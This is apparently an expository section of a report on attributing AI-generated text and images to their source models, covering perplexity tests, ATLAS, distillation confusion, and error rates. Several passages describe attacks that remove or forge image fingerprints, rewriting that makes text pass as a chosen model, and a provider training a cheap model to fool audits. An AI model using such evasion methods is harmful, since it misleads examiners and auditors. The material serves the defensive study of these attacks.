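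In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) build a test on this comparison. They calculate each model's log-perplexity on the text, its average surprisal per token, −(1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ), and attribute the text to the model with the lowest value. The test needs no trained classifier, and adding a candidate only requires running one more model.

The fingerprint test was tried on four open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen. Each model received the first 30 tokens of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote texts of 300 tokens. The test falsely attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to any one model. It missed at most 4% of a model's own texts, except for Llama 3, where it missed 14% of the news texts and 10% of the Wikipedia texts.

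Radvand and colleagues say the test misses some Llama 3 texts because Llama 3 resembles Llama 2. This seems to be only part of the explanation. The test must assign each missed text to another model on the list, and for the news articles, Llama 2 and Falcon each had a false attribution rate of 2%. The test therefore seems to have assigned about half of the missed texts to Falcon, which belongs to a different model family.

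They also prove that both kinds of error fall exponentially as the text gets longer, provided the models differ by some minimum amount. The proof supports the method but is of little use for setting a threshold. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the true model gives each token, on average, 2.7 times the probability its rival gives, which is a large difference, one part of their formula still does not fall below 1% until the text has about 165,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. In practice the test did well with 300 tokens, so an examiner would have to rely on measured error rates.

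A variant of the test, called source verification, checks whether a single named model wrote a text. The model's predictions are used to calculate the average surprise expected for its own text, and the test accepts a text if the actual surprise is within a tolerance *t* of that value. With false positives held to 1%, the test recognised between 72% and 100% of a model's texts, depending on the model and the subject. All the other texts in this experiment were written by humans, so the result is weak evidence that the test could reject a text by a different AI model.

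### Getting the probabilities

Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a model with published weights. For closed models, Radvand and colleagues list services from OpenAI, Cohere and Google that return token probabilities for at least some models, but Anthropic's service for Claude does not. The examiner can estimate missing probabilities by asking the model for the next token many times and counting the answers. In most of Radvand and colleagues' tests, about 1,000 samples per position nearly matched the exact probabilities. At that rate, a 300-token text requires 300,000 samples from each candidate model.

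The probability that a model assigns to an essay also depends on the prompt, so an examiner who omits or guesses the prompt will get a different probability. In these experiments, the prompt was the start of the article, which is easier to work with than an unknown conversation.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a system that does not need the candidates' own probabilities. It starts with one open model and trains a small set of extra weights for each candidate family, using sample texts from that family. With the Claude weights switched on, for example, the open model predicts Claude's writing better. ATLAS then compares how well the model predicts the disputed text with each set of weights. Like a classifier, it needs samples, but it decides by comparing probabilities.

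ATLAS also limits the influence of any single token by taking the ratio of two versions' probabilities at each token and capping it at 1. Without the cap, a rare name that one version predicts a thousand times better than another could outweigh a page of weaker evidence. A version's score still drops where a rival predicts better, but a huge lead adds nothing extra. In one comparison, the cap raised accuracy on new model versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

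### New subjects and new versions

Ko and colleagues tested how well ATLAS and other methods work on new kinds of text and new model versions, using texts of 90 to 220 words from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained each method on the oldest of four versions in each family, using news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews. They then tested it on newer versions, on patents and answers from a question-and-answer site, and on newer versions writing those new kinds of text. For the new kinds of text, they also told the models to write as a particular kind of person. With five families, random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

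| What changed since training | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.56% | 99.72% |
| Subject | 95.04% | 97.97% |
| Model version | 71.98% | 84.30% |
| Subject and version | 65.27% | 74.27% |

Under the original conditions, the two perform almost equally and look nearly perfect. They differ only when conditions change, and a new model version reduces accuracy much more than a new subject does. With both changes, ATLAS misidentifies the family of about one text in four, even with only five possible families. The test is harsh in one respect, because an examiner would normally add samples from newer versions as they come out. ATLAS needs fairly few samples. With 1,000 training texts per family, it did better on new versions than a leading classifier trained on about 30,000.

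### Models from the same family

As with images, telling members of a model family apart is harder than identifying the family. Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of Llama models, where guessing would be right half the time. Using their combined features, they identified the correct model between 61.4% and 72.1% of the time. The hardest pair to tell apart was the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Accuracy for that pair fell to 54.7% after full paraphrase and removal of surface cues.

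Other families varied widely:

| Pair | Accuracy on original text |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8B and 14B | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its later update | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9% |
| Mistral Small and Mistral Small 3.2 | 94.4% |

An examiner can infer little about how similar two models are from the fact that they belong to the same family. The two Mistral models are easy to separate even though they have the same number of parameters, while two sizes of Qwen 3 are nearly indistinguishable in a single text.

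Fine-tuning produces models that are even more similar. Modarres and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on mathematics problems, then added the resulting change in weights, Δ*W*, to the original weights, *W*₀, at different strengths: *W* = *W*₀ + αΔ*W*, where α runs from 0 to 1. The new model became easier to tell from the original as α increased. Averaged over all strengths, accuracy with a single kind of feature was 58% to 60% for Llama and 68% to 70% for Qwen. Models at neighbouring strengths were much harder to tell apart, with accuracy of 51% to 53% for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen. If a company gradually adjusts its model, each update may go unnoticed even though the last version clearly differs from the first.

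### Models trained on another model's output

Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), affects fingerprints. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, the accuracy of a classifier separating the two fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time because each had picked up much of its teacher's style.

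A student model can still differ from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues distinguished the two in three such pairs, with accuracies of 74.6% (Llama), 77.9% (Gemma) and 99.6% (Mistral). Paraphrasing and removing surface cues reduced these to 65.6%, 62.8% and 83.1%. An examiner who has samples from both models therefore has a reasonable chance of telling which one wrote a text.

The worst confusion arises when the student is missing from the list of candidates. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on only GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it texts from six students whose teachers were known. For each student, ATLAS assigned between 63.3% and 93.6% of the texts to the true teacher's family. It assigned most texts from two students of GPT to GPT, even though the students were built on different base models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes identifying a teacher by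 comparison with a reference model, and reports that the result depends only moderately on the choice of reference.

This is useful for finding a teacher, but it means a test can attribute the student's text to the teacher. Ko and colleagues also tested widely used models with no confirmed teacher. ATLAS assigned 93.8% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, along with 85.2% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% of those from GLM 5.2. It assigned 90.6% of the texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. A version of ATLAS that can return "none" did so for at most 0.4% of these texts, but for 68% and 75% of the texts from two older models with no reported link to the three families.

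A quite different method gave a similar result for Kimi. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), five frontier models had to name the source of a text without a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models by 11 companies. The three strongest examiners attributed almost every text by Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits public reports of distillation.

Resemblance alone does not prove distillation. ATLAS could output only three names, and it also assigned most texts by Grok 4.7 and four other models to GPT. A model could presumably pick up ChatGPT's style from ordinary training data, since so much of the web now contains ChatGPT's text.

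A classifier can misattribute text from a model it wasn't trained on, and adding that model to its training can solve much of the problem. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training, it assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Grok's style was distinctive enough for a classifier trained on both models to tell them apart 97.7% of the time.

### Pooling several texts

Several texts from the same source can make up for weak evidence in each one. Take the hardest Llama pair, for which a classifier is right 61.4% of the time. If an examiner has 25 texts by one of the two models and takes a majority vote, the vote is right whenever the classifier gets at least 13 texts right. If the texts are independent, the probability is

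Σₖ₌₁₃²⁵ C(25, *k*) × 0.614ᵏ × 0.386²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.88,

where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* texts out of 25. With 101 texts it is about 99%. If somebody has paraphrased the texts and removed their surface cues, each one is worth much less. At 54.7% accuracy, the examiner would need about 155 independent texts to reach 88%.

Texts from one prompt are not independent in the way this calculation requires. The 61.4% figure is an average over hundreds of prompts, and the classifier will do better on some than on others. Suppose it is right 80% of the time on half of the prompts and 42.8% on the other half, which also averages 61.4%. If all 101 texts answer one of the easier prompts, the vote is almost certain to be right, but if they answer one of the harder prompts, it is right only about 7% of the time, because the classifier is usually wrong on those prompts and pooling amplifies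 the error. An examiner who doesn't know which kind of prompt it was has about a 54% chance of being right, which is lower than the 61.4% for a single text.

Texts from one user have the same problem in a milder form. A user may always tell the model to write short sentences, ask about the same subject or run every answer through the same paraphrasing tool. Each habit biases the classifier in the same direction on every text. If the classifier's results on any two texts have a correlation of ρ, then *n* texts carry roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 25 texts count as about 7, and the vote is right only about 74% of the time. Using 101 texts, which count as about 9, raises that only to about 76%. At this correlation, no number of texts would count for more than 10. The user may also have switched models partway through, in which case it makes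 no sense to vote for one source.

Anubis, a tool for computer code from Canonne, Pote and Sarkar's *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025), deals with both difficulties by comparing programs of similar probability. It tests whether most programs in a set came from one named model or very few did, which allows for mixed sources. Anubis first draws the same number of new programs from the named model. It then sorts both sets into groups by how probable each program is under that model, with each group spanning a factor of two in probability. If the proportion of programs in each group differs between the sets, Anubis rejects the named model. Otherwise, it checks within each group whether the same programs appear equally often in both sets.

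Because the fresh programs answer the same prompt as the disputed ones, an unusual prompt affects both sets equally. Canonne and colleagues tested this on 164 programming problems, with 2,000 programs per problem from each of three small models. Anubis distinguished sets in which the named model produced at least 90% of the programs from sets in which it produced at most 30%, with an AUC above 90%. They report reliability of at least 80% with 1,000 programs.

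Anubis requires the named model's probabilities as well as the prompt, so it has the same access problem as the other probability tests. It also requires far more material than is available in most disputes. Someone examining a large dataset of generated code might have 1,000 answers to one problem, but a teacher with a class's essays would not.

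## Testing fingerprints against removal and forgery

The designer of a watermark can strengthen it in advance against likely edits. An intrinsic fingerprint has no designer, so whether it survives depends on the model that left it and the test used to detect it. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez attacked 14 published fingerprint tests for images. Earlier studies of attackers who adapted to the test covered only particular methods, and none tried forgery.

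### What the attackers knew

The experiment used 12 generators: six GANs, three diffusion models and three variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress pictures into short codes and rebuild them. All 12 were trained on the same face photographs and produced images of the same size, so a test could not identify a model by subject or size. Yao and Juarez trained each test on 1,000 images per generator. They then attacked up to 100 images from each generator, leaving out any that the test had already misattributed.

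The study covered attackers with three levels of knowledge, none of whom could see inside the generators. A white-box attacker can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the test's result. A black-box attacker who knows the list of candidates can generate images from each, train a substitute classifier and alter images to fool it, hoping they will also fool the real test. A black-box attacker who doesn't know the list can only apply an ordinary edit: slight noise, slight blur, light JPEG compression, or shrinking the image by 10% and enlarging it again.

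Attackers using the first two approaches could change each colour value by at most 2.5% of its range, or about 6 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Two standard measures of visual similarity showed little loss of quality, and Yao and Juarez could not see the changes in a sample they inspected.

The table gives rounded results for 11 of the methods, which Yao and Juarez label by first author and year. The other three methods were right less than 40% of the time even before an attack, because their designers meant them only to separate AI images from photographs. Random guessing would be right 8% of the time.

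| Method and what it examines | Accuracy before attack | Removal, white-box | Removal, substitute classifier | Removal, best simple edit | Forgery, white-box | Forgery, substitute classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang20, features learned by a network | 98% | 100% | 78% | 49% | 100% | 6% |
| Giudice21, frequencies in small blocks | 95% | 100% | 93% | 81% | 99% | 14% |
| Nataraj19, pairs of nearby colour values | 91% | 98% | 85% | 51% | 52% | 11% |
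| Qian20, learned frequency features | 90% | 91% | 82% | 76% | 18% | 13% |
| Song24-SL, distance from real images in learned features | 88% | 84% | 56% | 35% | 10% | 7% |
| Nowroozi22, colour values across channels | 87% | 85% | 85% | 42% | 12% | 10% |
| Song24-Freq, distance from real images in frequencies | 84% | 31% | 71% | 69% | 3% | 7% |
| Durall20, frequency spectrum | 81% | 100% | 99% | 94% | 58% | 18% |
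| Dzanic20, how the spectrum declines in fine detail | 79% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 26% | 26% |
| Marra19a, noise residuals | 67% | 100% | 10% | 14% | 98% | under 1% |
| Song24-RGB, distance from real images in pixels | 64% | 91% | 2% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

White-box attacks removed the fingerprint from more than 80% of images for 11 of the 14 methods. Attackers with only a substitute classifier succeeded on more than half the images for nine methods, and a single simple edit did the same for six. Yao told the University of Edinburgh in March 2026 that the team had expected sophisticated attacks to work, but that the effect of everyday edits was "a real wake-up call". The edits were mild, probably milder than the compression that many social platforms apply.

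Some of these figures depend on how good the attack was. Song24-Freq seems to resist white-box attackers better than black-box ones, which makes little sense, since a white-box attacker could also train a substitute. The white-box attack needed a mathematical approximation of this method, and the approximation was evidently poor. Yao and Juarez also tried six settings per image and counted a success if any worked, which favours a black-box attacker, who in practice couldn't tell which of the six versions had fooled the test.

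### Accuracy without resistance

Wang20 was the most accurate method on unaltered images, at 98.5%, but white-box attackers removed the fingerprint from every image it had attributed correctly. Marra19a, which uses the noise residuals that Marra and colleagues proposed for GANs, identified the right generator only 66.7% of the time. However, attackers with a substitute classifier overturned just 9.6% of its correct attributions, compared with 78.2% of Wang20's. After that attack, Marra19a would still be right about 60% of the time (0.667 × 0.904), and Wang20 about 21% (0.985 × 0.218). An examiner who expects tampering might therefore prefer Marra19a, despite its lower accuracy on unaltered images.

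Yao and Juarez suggest that residuals contain structure that an attacker can't easily erase without seeing the test. They explain the resistance of Song24-RGB differently. Images from one generator probably lie close together when the test compares pixels directly, and the limit on pixel changes keeps an altered image near the rest. If so, an attacker willing to accept visible damage could do better.

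Neither method is safe if the attacker can inspect it. White-box removal succeeded on every image for Marra19a and on 91% for Song24-RGB. Their advantage depends on the attacker having to use a substitute that differs from the real test, so they could lose it if the real test leaked.

The results for Wang20 also show that a single trial can be unreliable. Yao and Juarez trained and attacked each test five times. Resizing removed Wang20's fingerprint from 49% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs. Two laboratories could train the same network on the same generators and reach opposite conclusions about whether the fingerprint survives resizing.

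An image that escapes attribution may still be recognisable as AI-generated, because nothing in this experiment required the altered image to resemble a photograph.

### Framing a chosen model

Forgery succeeded less often than removal. With a substitute classifier, the average forgery rate across all 14 methods was about 9%, and the highest was 25.5%, for Dzanic20. Some of these successes were probably luck, because the same kind of attack removed the fingerprint from 59% of images on average. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 11 generators, about 5% of images would be attributed to any given one. White-box attackers succeeded far more often, with forgery rates between 98% and 100% for four methods.

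A closed-set test divides all possible feature values into regions, one for each candidate model. An attacker can remove a fingerprint by moving the image across the nearest border, but forging one requires reaching a particular region, which may be far away with other regions in between. With only two candidates, removal and forgery are the same task, because leaving one region means entering the other. Adding more candidates makes forgery harder but leaves removal about as easy.

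Results from *SPRINT* support this explanation. In that paper, Yao and Juarez repeated the substitute attack on seven of the methods, first with the 12 generators and then with six closely related ones. With fewer candidates, the average removal rate fell slightly, from 73% to 69%, but the average forgery rate rose from 9% to 22%. For Wang20 alone, forgery rose from 6% to 54%. Part of the increase is probably because the six models were more alike. Still, forgery will probably become easier when an examiner narrows the list to a few suspects.

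The averages also assume a randomly chosen target, but a real forger may want to implicate a particular company or may settle for whichever model is easiest to imitate. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, the generators that best resisted removal tended to be the easiest to frame. Diffusion models and VAEs tended to fit this description, while GANs were easier to remove fingerprints from and harder to frame. If a generator's region is small and isolated, an image can leave it easily, but other images are hard to steer into it. If the region has plenty of room around it, images should be harder to move out and easier to steer in.

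Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, so this pattern would make Stability AI easier to frame. But Yao and Juarez found the pattern clearer under some tests than others, and a generator that was easy to frame under one method was not always easy to frame under another. They also tested only faces, at a fairly low resolution.

### A test built around a secret

In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez try to deny the attacker a view of the test. They publish the method, but each examiner builds a test around a secret key:

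1. For each candidate model, software uses the key to pick 32 of the image's colour values. A 256 by 256 image has 196,608 of them, three for each pixel.
2. The examiner trains a network on that model's images to predict the 32 values. The network condenses the whole picture into a short summary first, which makes it hard to copy the values directly.
3. For a disputed image, the examiner compares each network's predictions with the actual values and names the model whose network has the smallest error.

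For candidate *j* with secret positions *S*ⱼ, the error is

*e*ⱼ = (1/32) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)², summed over the positions *i* in *S*ⱼ,

where *r*ᵢ is the predicted value and *x*ᵢ the actual one. Suppose there were only three positions for each model. At model A's positions the image has the values 0.62, 0.40 and 0.75, and A's network predicts 0.60, 0.43 and 0.74, so the error is (0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0001)/3 ≈ 0.0005. At model B's positions the values are 0.20, 0.55 and 0.81, and B's network predicts 0.28, 0.49 and 0.81, giving an error of about 0.0033. The test names A.

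Each network learns how pixels depend on one another in one model's images, and its predictions get worse on images from other models. These dependencies are the fingerprint, and the secret key only determines which of them the examiner checks.

SPRINT correctly identified the source of 99.17% of images from the 12 generators and 98.83% from the six related ones, which differ only in the number of training photographs and how the developers varied them. Yao and Juarez allowed attackers changes twice as large as in the earlier study. Attackers who knew everything except the key built their own version of the test with a guessed key and attacked that. With 12 candidates, they removed the fingerprint from 0.54% of images and forged it in 0.10%. With six, they removed it from 0.83% and forged it in 0.22%. Attacks using substitute classifiers did about as badly, removing the fingerprint from at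 most 1.02% of images and forging it in at most 0.19%. In the same experiments, white-box attacks on Wang20 removed every fingerprint, and at least 99% of forgeries succeeded.

The comparison with Wang20 is uneven because attackers had the real Wang20 test but only a guessed version of SPRINT. Another experiment reveals some of the true positions to the attacker to measure how much of the protection depends on keeping them secret.

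| Secret positions revealed | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 8 of 32 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 16 of 32 | 16.4% | 3.2% |
| 24 of 32 | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| All 32 | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The test tolerates a small leak, but removal becomes a serious threat once an attacker knows half the positions. Secrecy is only part of what protects the fingerprint. The simple edits, which don't target the key, removed SPRINT's fingerprint from at most 2.4% of images, so the pixel relationships it uses seem fairly sturdy in themselves, at least under edits this mild.

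Hiding part of an ordinary test works less well. When Yao and Juarez hid 31 of the 63 numbers that Giudice21 uses, the success rate of forgery by an attacker who could see the other 32 fell from 99.8% to 14.9%. But removal still succeeded 76% of the time, and the test's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94% to 77%.

SPRINT's low attack success rates apply only to attackers who never query the detector. An attacker who could submit altered images and see the results might learn which changes work, but Yao and Juarez did not test this. SPRINT would therefore need a new security evaluation before an examiner could offer it as a public website like Google's SynthID Detector. Yao and Juarez recommend it for a known set of models, not for images from anywhere on the internet. The examiner must also be able to generate images with every candidate model, and the published results cover only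 faces.

SPRINT can also check whether an image came from a particular model, using only that model's images for training. At a threshold that accepted 95% of genuine images, it wrongly accepted an average of 2.2% of images from the five related models. The errors were concentrated in a few pairs of models, especially pairs that differed mainly in the number of training photographs. Yao and Juarez did not attack this version of the test.

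### Where a fingerprint starts to resemble a watermark

A secret key weakens the usual distinction between fingerprint and watermark security. The trace in the image is still unintended, and the provider doesn't have to cooperate, but the examiner, like a watermark operator, must now guard a key and limit access to the detector. To check a SPRINT result, an outside expert would need either the original key or an independent test with a new one. The independent test seems better because it keeps the original key secret and also shows whether the result depended on the particular positions used.

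Recovering from a leaked key is easier with SPRINT than with a watermark. A provider can't change the watermark in images that people have already downloaded, so a stolen watermark key puts all of them at risk. With SPRINT, an examiner can choose new positions, retrain the networks and test the same image again, provided that the candidate models are still available. If someone altered the image using the old key, the new test might expose the change, though nobody has shown this experimentally.

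### Making one language model pass as another

Evidence on deliberate imitation in text is limited. Two studies from 2026 test it directly, but one covers only summaries and the other uses small models that are now about two years old.

*Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* tests whether an attacker can rewrite a finished text so that a classifier attributes it to a chosen model. The texts were summaries by inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT. Four classifiers identified the source of unaltered summaries 85.9% of the time on average. The attacker could not inspect or query these classifiers, but knew the names of the candidate models and had separate sample texts from each.

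Simple prompting achieved little. When a language model was asked to imitate the target using the best published method, the classifiers attributed its output to the target 33.1% of the time. That method moved 75% of attributions away from the true source, so an even split among the three other models would have given the target 25% by chance. A more elaborate procedure, with tailored instructions and a selection step, reached 50.7%, and a small model trained on the results of that procedure reached 60.8% overall and 70.2% on news. A forger with suitable samples and some training effort can therefore often get text attributed to a chosen model, even by a test that works well on ordinary text.

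How often imitation succeeded depended heavily on the target model. Claude was the hardest to imitate, with an average success rate of 39.7%, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three. The rate for Claude also varied with the kind of text, from about 5% for summaries of scientific papers to 70% for news.

Adding Gemma, Google's family of open models, to the classifiers' possible answers cut the forgery success rate on the same rewritten news summaries from about 70% to 41%. The researchers then trained the rewriting model further on summaries written by Gemma. Its rewrites of these passed as the work of a chosen commercial model 68.3% of the time, even with Gemma among the possible answers. The researchers did not retrain the classifiers on forged texts, which would be the obvious next step for an examiner. Software, not human raters, judged whether the rewrites kept the facts of the original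 summaries.

The second study, *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026), considers a provider that cheats an audit. The provider advertises a strong model but serves a cheaper one that it has trained to imitate the strong one. It knows how the audit works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions. The table shows how often the imitation passed each of three audits.

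| Model served and model claimed | Questions designed to reveal identity | Sun and colleagues' classifier | Statistical comparison of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as Gemma 7B | 95% | 59% | 23% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Qwen2 7B | 76% | 71% | 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini as Phi-3 Medium | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemma 2B as Qwen2 7B | 0% | 95% | 33% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as Gemma 7B | 6% | 97% | 7% |

Whether an imitation was caught depended at least as much on the type of audit as on the imitation itself. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which looks at ordinary answers, was easier to fool when the two models came from different families. That may be because unrelated models differ in obvious habits that training can copy, while the classifier must rely on subtler signs to separate models from the same family. The identity questions almost always exposed these cross-family imitations, so an auditor who ran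 both tests would have caught most of them.

The statistical comparison is harder to interpret. Its pass rates are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each comes from only 30 trials. Qwen2 1.5B passed as the larger Qwen2 model 33% of the time before the training, so 40% afterward may not be a real improvement.

Zhang and colleagues also tried prompting alone, showing the weaker model five answers from the stronger one. This fooled Sun and colleagues' classifier 23%, 64% and 71% of the time within the three families, but only 4% and 17% across families. For Phi-3, prompting worked better than training, although the unaltered small model already fooled the classifier 29% of the time.

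The disguised Gemma 2B imitated the stronger model's style but did not gain its abilities. It scored 9% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the stronger model scored 50%. Someone who can question a suspicious service could therefore test its competence as well as its style, but this check isn't possible with only a single anonymous text.

*DITTO* (2025) describes how training can also teach a model to imitate another model's watermark, so that a detector attributes the imitator's text to the wrong source.

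### A signature that is hard to imitate

A model's probabilities contain a trace that is much harder to forge than its style. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a geometric property of nearly all current language models. Just before its last layer, the model rescales a vector of *d* numbers to a fixed length, so every such vector is a point on a sphere in *d* dimensions. The last layer then stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere into a *d*-dimensional ellipse unique to that model, and each point on the ellipse gives the scores for all possible next tokens.

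An examiner who knows a model's ellipse can check whether an output came from that model by reversing the last step and measuring whether the result lies on the original sphere. The full set of probabilities for one token is enough for this check. In tests with four open models, the true source was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even against a slightly earlier checkpoint of the same model.

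A forger who doesn't have the model's weights would first have to work out the ellipse from its outputs. With the best known method, the computation grows with the sixth power of *d*. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a tiny model with *d* = 64. For a model with *d* = 4,096, the same calculation would take about 69 billion (64⁶) times as long. They have not proved that no faster method exists, so they call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable.

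The ellipse works like a secret key: anyone who knows it can both check the signature and fake it, so it offers no protection against forgery for models with published weights. Checking the signature also requires the probabilities, which a provider might give to an auditor but nobody can read from an essay or a social media post.

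## Counting and reporting false attributions

Papers on attribution usually report accuracy, but someone accused because of a match needs to know the false attribution rate. That rate also depends on sources that a paper's tests may not have included.

### Sources missing from the list

Livne and colleagues' closed-set classifier identified the correct generator out of 27 for 95.0% of images. Each generator supplied the same number of test images, and each error attributed an image to one of the 26 other generators. The average false attribution rate per generator was therefore 0.05/26, or about 0.19%.

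That figure covers only images from the 27 generators. If the true source isn't one of them, every attribution is false, so the false attribution rates for the 27 models add up to 100% and average 3.7%, about 19 times as high. The rate for a close relative of the true source could be near 100%. Real photographs cause the same problem because the classifier has no category for them. It has to assign every image, even a plain grey rectangle, to one of the generators.

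Allowing the answer "unknown" solves only part of this problem. In another experiment, Livne and colleagues trained the classifier on 17 of the generators and hid the other 10, repeating this with five random splits. The classifier named the right generator for 95.8% of images from the 17. They then set a confidence threshold that kept 95% of images from known generators and counted how many images from hidden generators fell below it.

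| Generator left off the list | Images correctly rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Midjourney 7 | 69% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41% |
| Juggernaut, a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion XL | 18% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Averaged over all the hidden generators and splits, the test rejected about 52% of the images and attributed the other 48% to a known model. If half the images in a batch came from unlisted generators, about a third of the attributions would be wrong for that reason alone.

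Some of the failures are easy to explain because a related model was still on the list. Midjourney 7 remained when Midjourney 6 was hidden, and fine-tunes usually had a relative there too. But the benchmark includes no other model from the families of DALL·E 3 or Grok 2, and the classifier still confidently attributed most of their images to other models. An examiner therefore can't assume that a test will reject an unlisted model just because it is unrelated to the listed ones. In the Tennessee case, an investigator without samples from Grok could easily attribute a Grok image to another company's model. Text classifiers have the same weakness, as Sun and colleagues found when theirs assigned most of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

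### Base rates

Suppose a platform checks a million images, of which 1%, or 10,000, come from model M. The test correctly attributes 95% of these, or 9,500, to M. If the false attribution rate is 1%, the test also attributes 9,900 of the other 990,000 images to M. More than half of its attributions to M are then wrong, even though both error rates seem low. With a false attribution rate of 0.01%, only 99 are wrong.

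The same calculation works for a single image if it is written in odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

For a test that returns only "match" or "no match", the likelihood ratio of a match is the share of M's images that match divided by the false attribution rate. Here it is 0.95/0.01 = 95. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 before the test. A match raises them to 95 to 99, which is a 49% probability that M made the image. The table shows this probability at other base rates.

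| Share of images that M made | False attribution rate of 1% | False attribution rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 90.5% |

A platform that scans every upload is probably near the bottom of the table for most models, while an investigator who has already narrowed the source to two apps may be near the top. So the same match can be almost conclusive for the investigator and nearly worthless for the platform.

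Even the better test can make many wrong accusations when images come from unlisted sources. Suppose that 10,000 of the million images come from a fine-tune of M that the developers never tested, and that the test assigns 80% of them to M. This adds 8,000 wrong accusations to the 98 from the remaining images. Only 54% of the accusations would then be correct, although the published false attribution rate would still be 0.01%.

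### Trying many keys or candidates

The green-list example earlier gave a z-score that unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 passages. That applies to one key. If an examiner tries *n* keys, each with a chance *p* of an accidental match, the chance of at least one such match is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

provided the results are independent. With 1,000 keys, this is about 1.1%. Simply adding up the chances gives 1,000/90,000, also about 1.1%, and the true figure can't exceed this sum even if the results are not independent. A provider that gave each of a million customers a separate key would expect an unmarked passage to match about 11 of them.

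The examiner can compensate by requiring stronger evidence from each key. To keep the overall chance of a false attribution at 1 in 90,000 with 1,000 keys, each key needs a threshold that unmarked text reaches only once in 90 million passages. In a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary on the green list, this raises the requirement from 130 green tokens to 140.

Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, analyse systems that use the best score among all customers' keys to decide whether a text has a watermark at all. At a fixed detection rate, these systems raise more false alarms as they add customers. Fu and Russell propose dividing the tokens between two marks, one shared by all customers and one that identifies a customer. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which mark each token carries. The detector can then test for the shared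 mark once, however many customers there are. However, each mark has fewer tokens, which matters most in short texts. The detector could also find the shared mark correctly and still pick the wrong customer.

Searching within a document raises the same problem. *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the formula above when a detector doesn't know where the marked text begins and must try many starting points. *WaterSeeker* (2024) searches a long document for a marked passage one window at a time, with the false positive rate for each window set at one in a million. Because the windows overlap, their results are not independent, so the paper uses simulations to check the error rate for whole documents.

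Fingerprint tests also risk more false matches when an examiner runs source verification against one model after another. If each test wrongly accepts 2% of outputs and the errors are independent, testing 50 candidates would produce at least one false match 64% of the time. Related models tend to match the same images, so the actual figure would probably be lower. The examiner can measure it by running the whole search on outputs that none of the candidates made and counting how often at least one candidate matches.

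An examiner can also run many tests without realizing it. Trying several crops of an image, or several detectors, and reporting only the one that found a match raises the chance of a false attribution, just as trying several keys does.

### Error rates from theory

For a text watermark, researchers can calculate the error rate from a statistical model, as in the green-list example. They can then report very small error rates without testing millions of texts, but only if the tokens in unmarked text are green independently of one another.

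In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) measured how often watermark detectors wrongly flagged unmarked text. They used 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each, whereas earlier studies had used only about 500 unmarked texts. They tested every text with ten keys, giving a million results for each version of the watermark. With the usual z-test, false positives were much more common than the theory predicted, especially at strict thresholds.

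One cause of the excess false positives was the normal approximation, which is unreliable for short or repetitive texts. The other was repetition, such as an article that keeps mentioning Barack Obama. One article about a genus of insects repeated the same formatting tokens so often that it got a score an unmarked text should, in theory, reach only once in 10²¹ cases. Fernandez and colleagues replaced the approximation with an exact binomial calculation and ignored repeats. The measured rates then matched the theory almost exactly, except in a version whose green list doesn't depend on earlier tokens, where false positives were still slightly too common.

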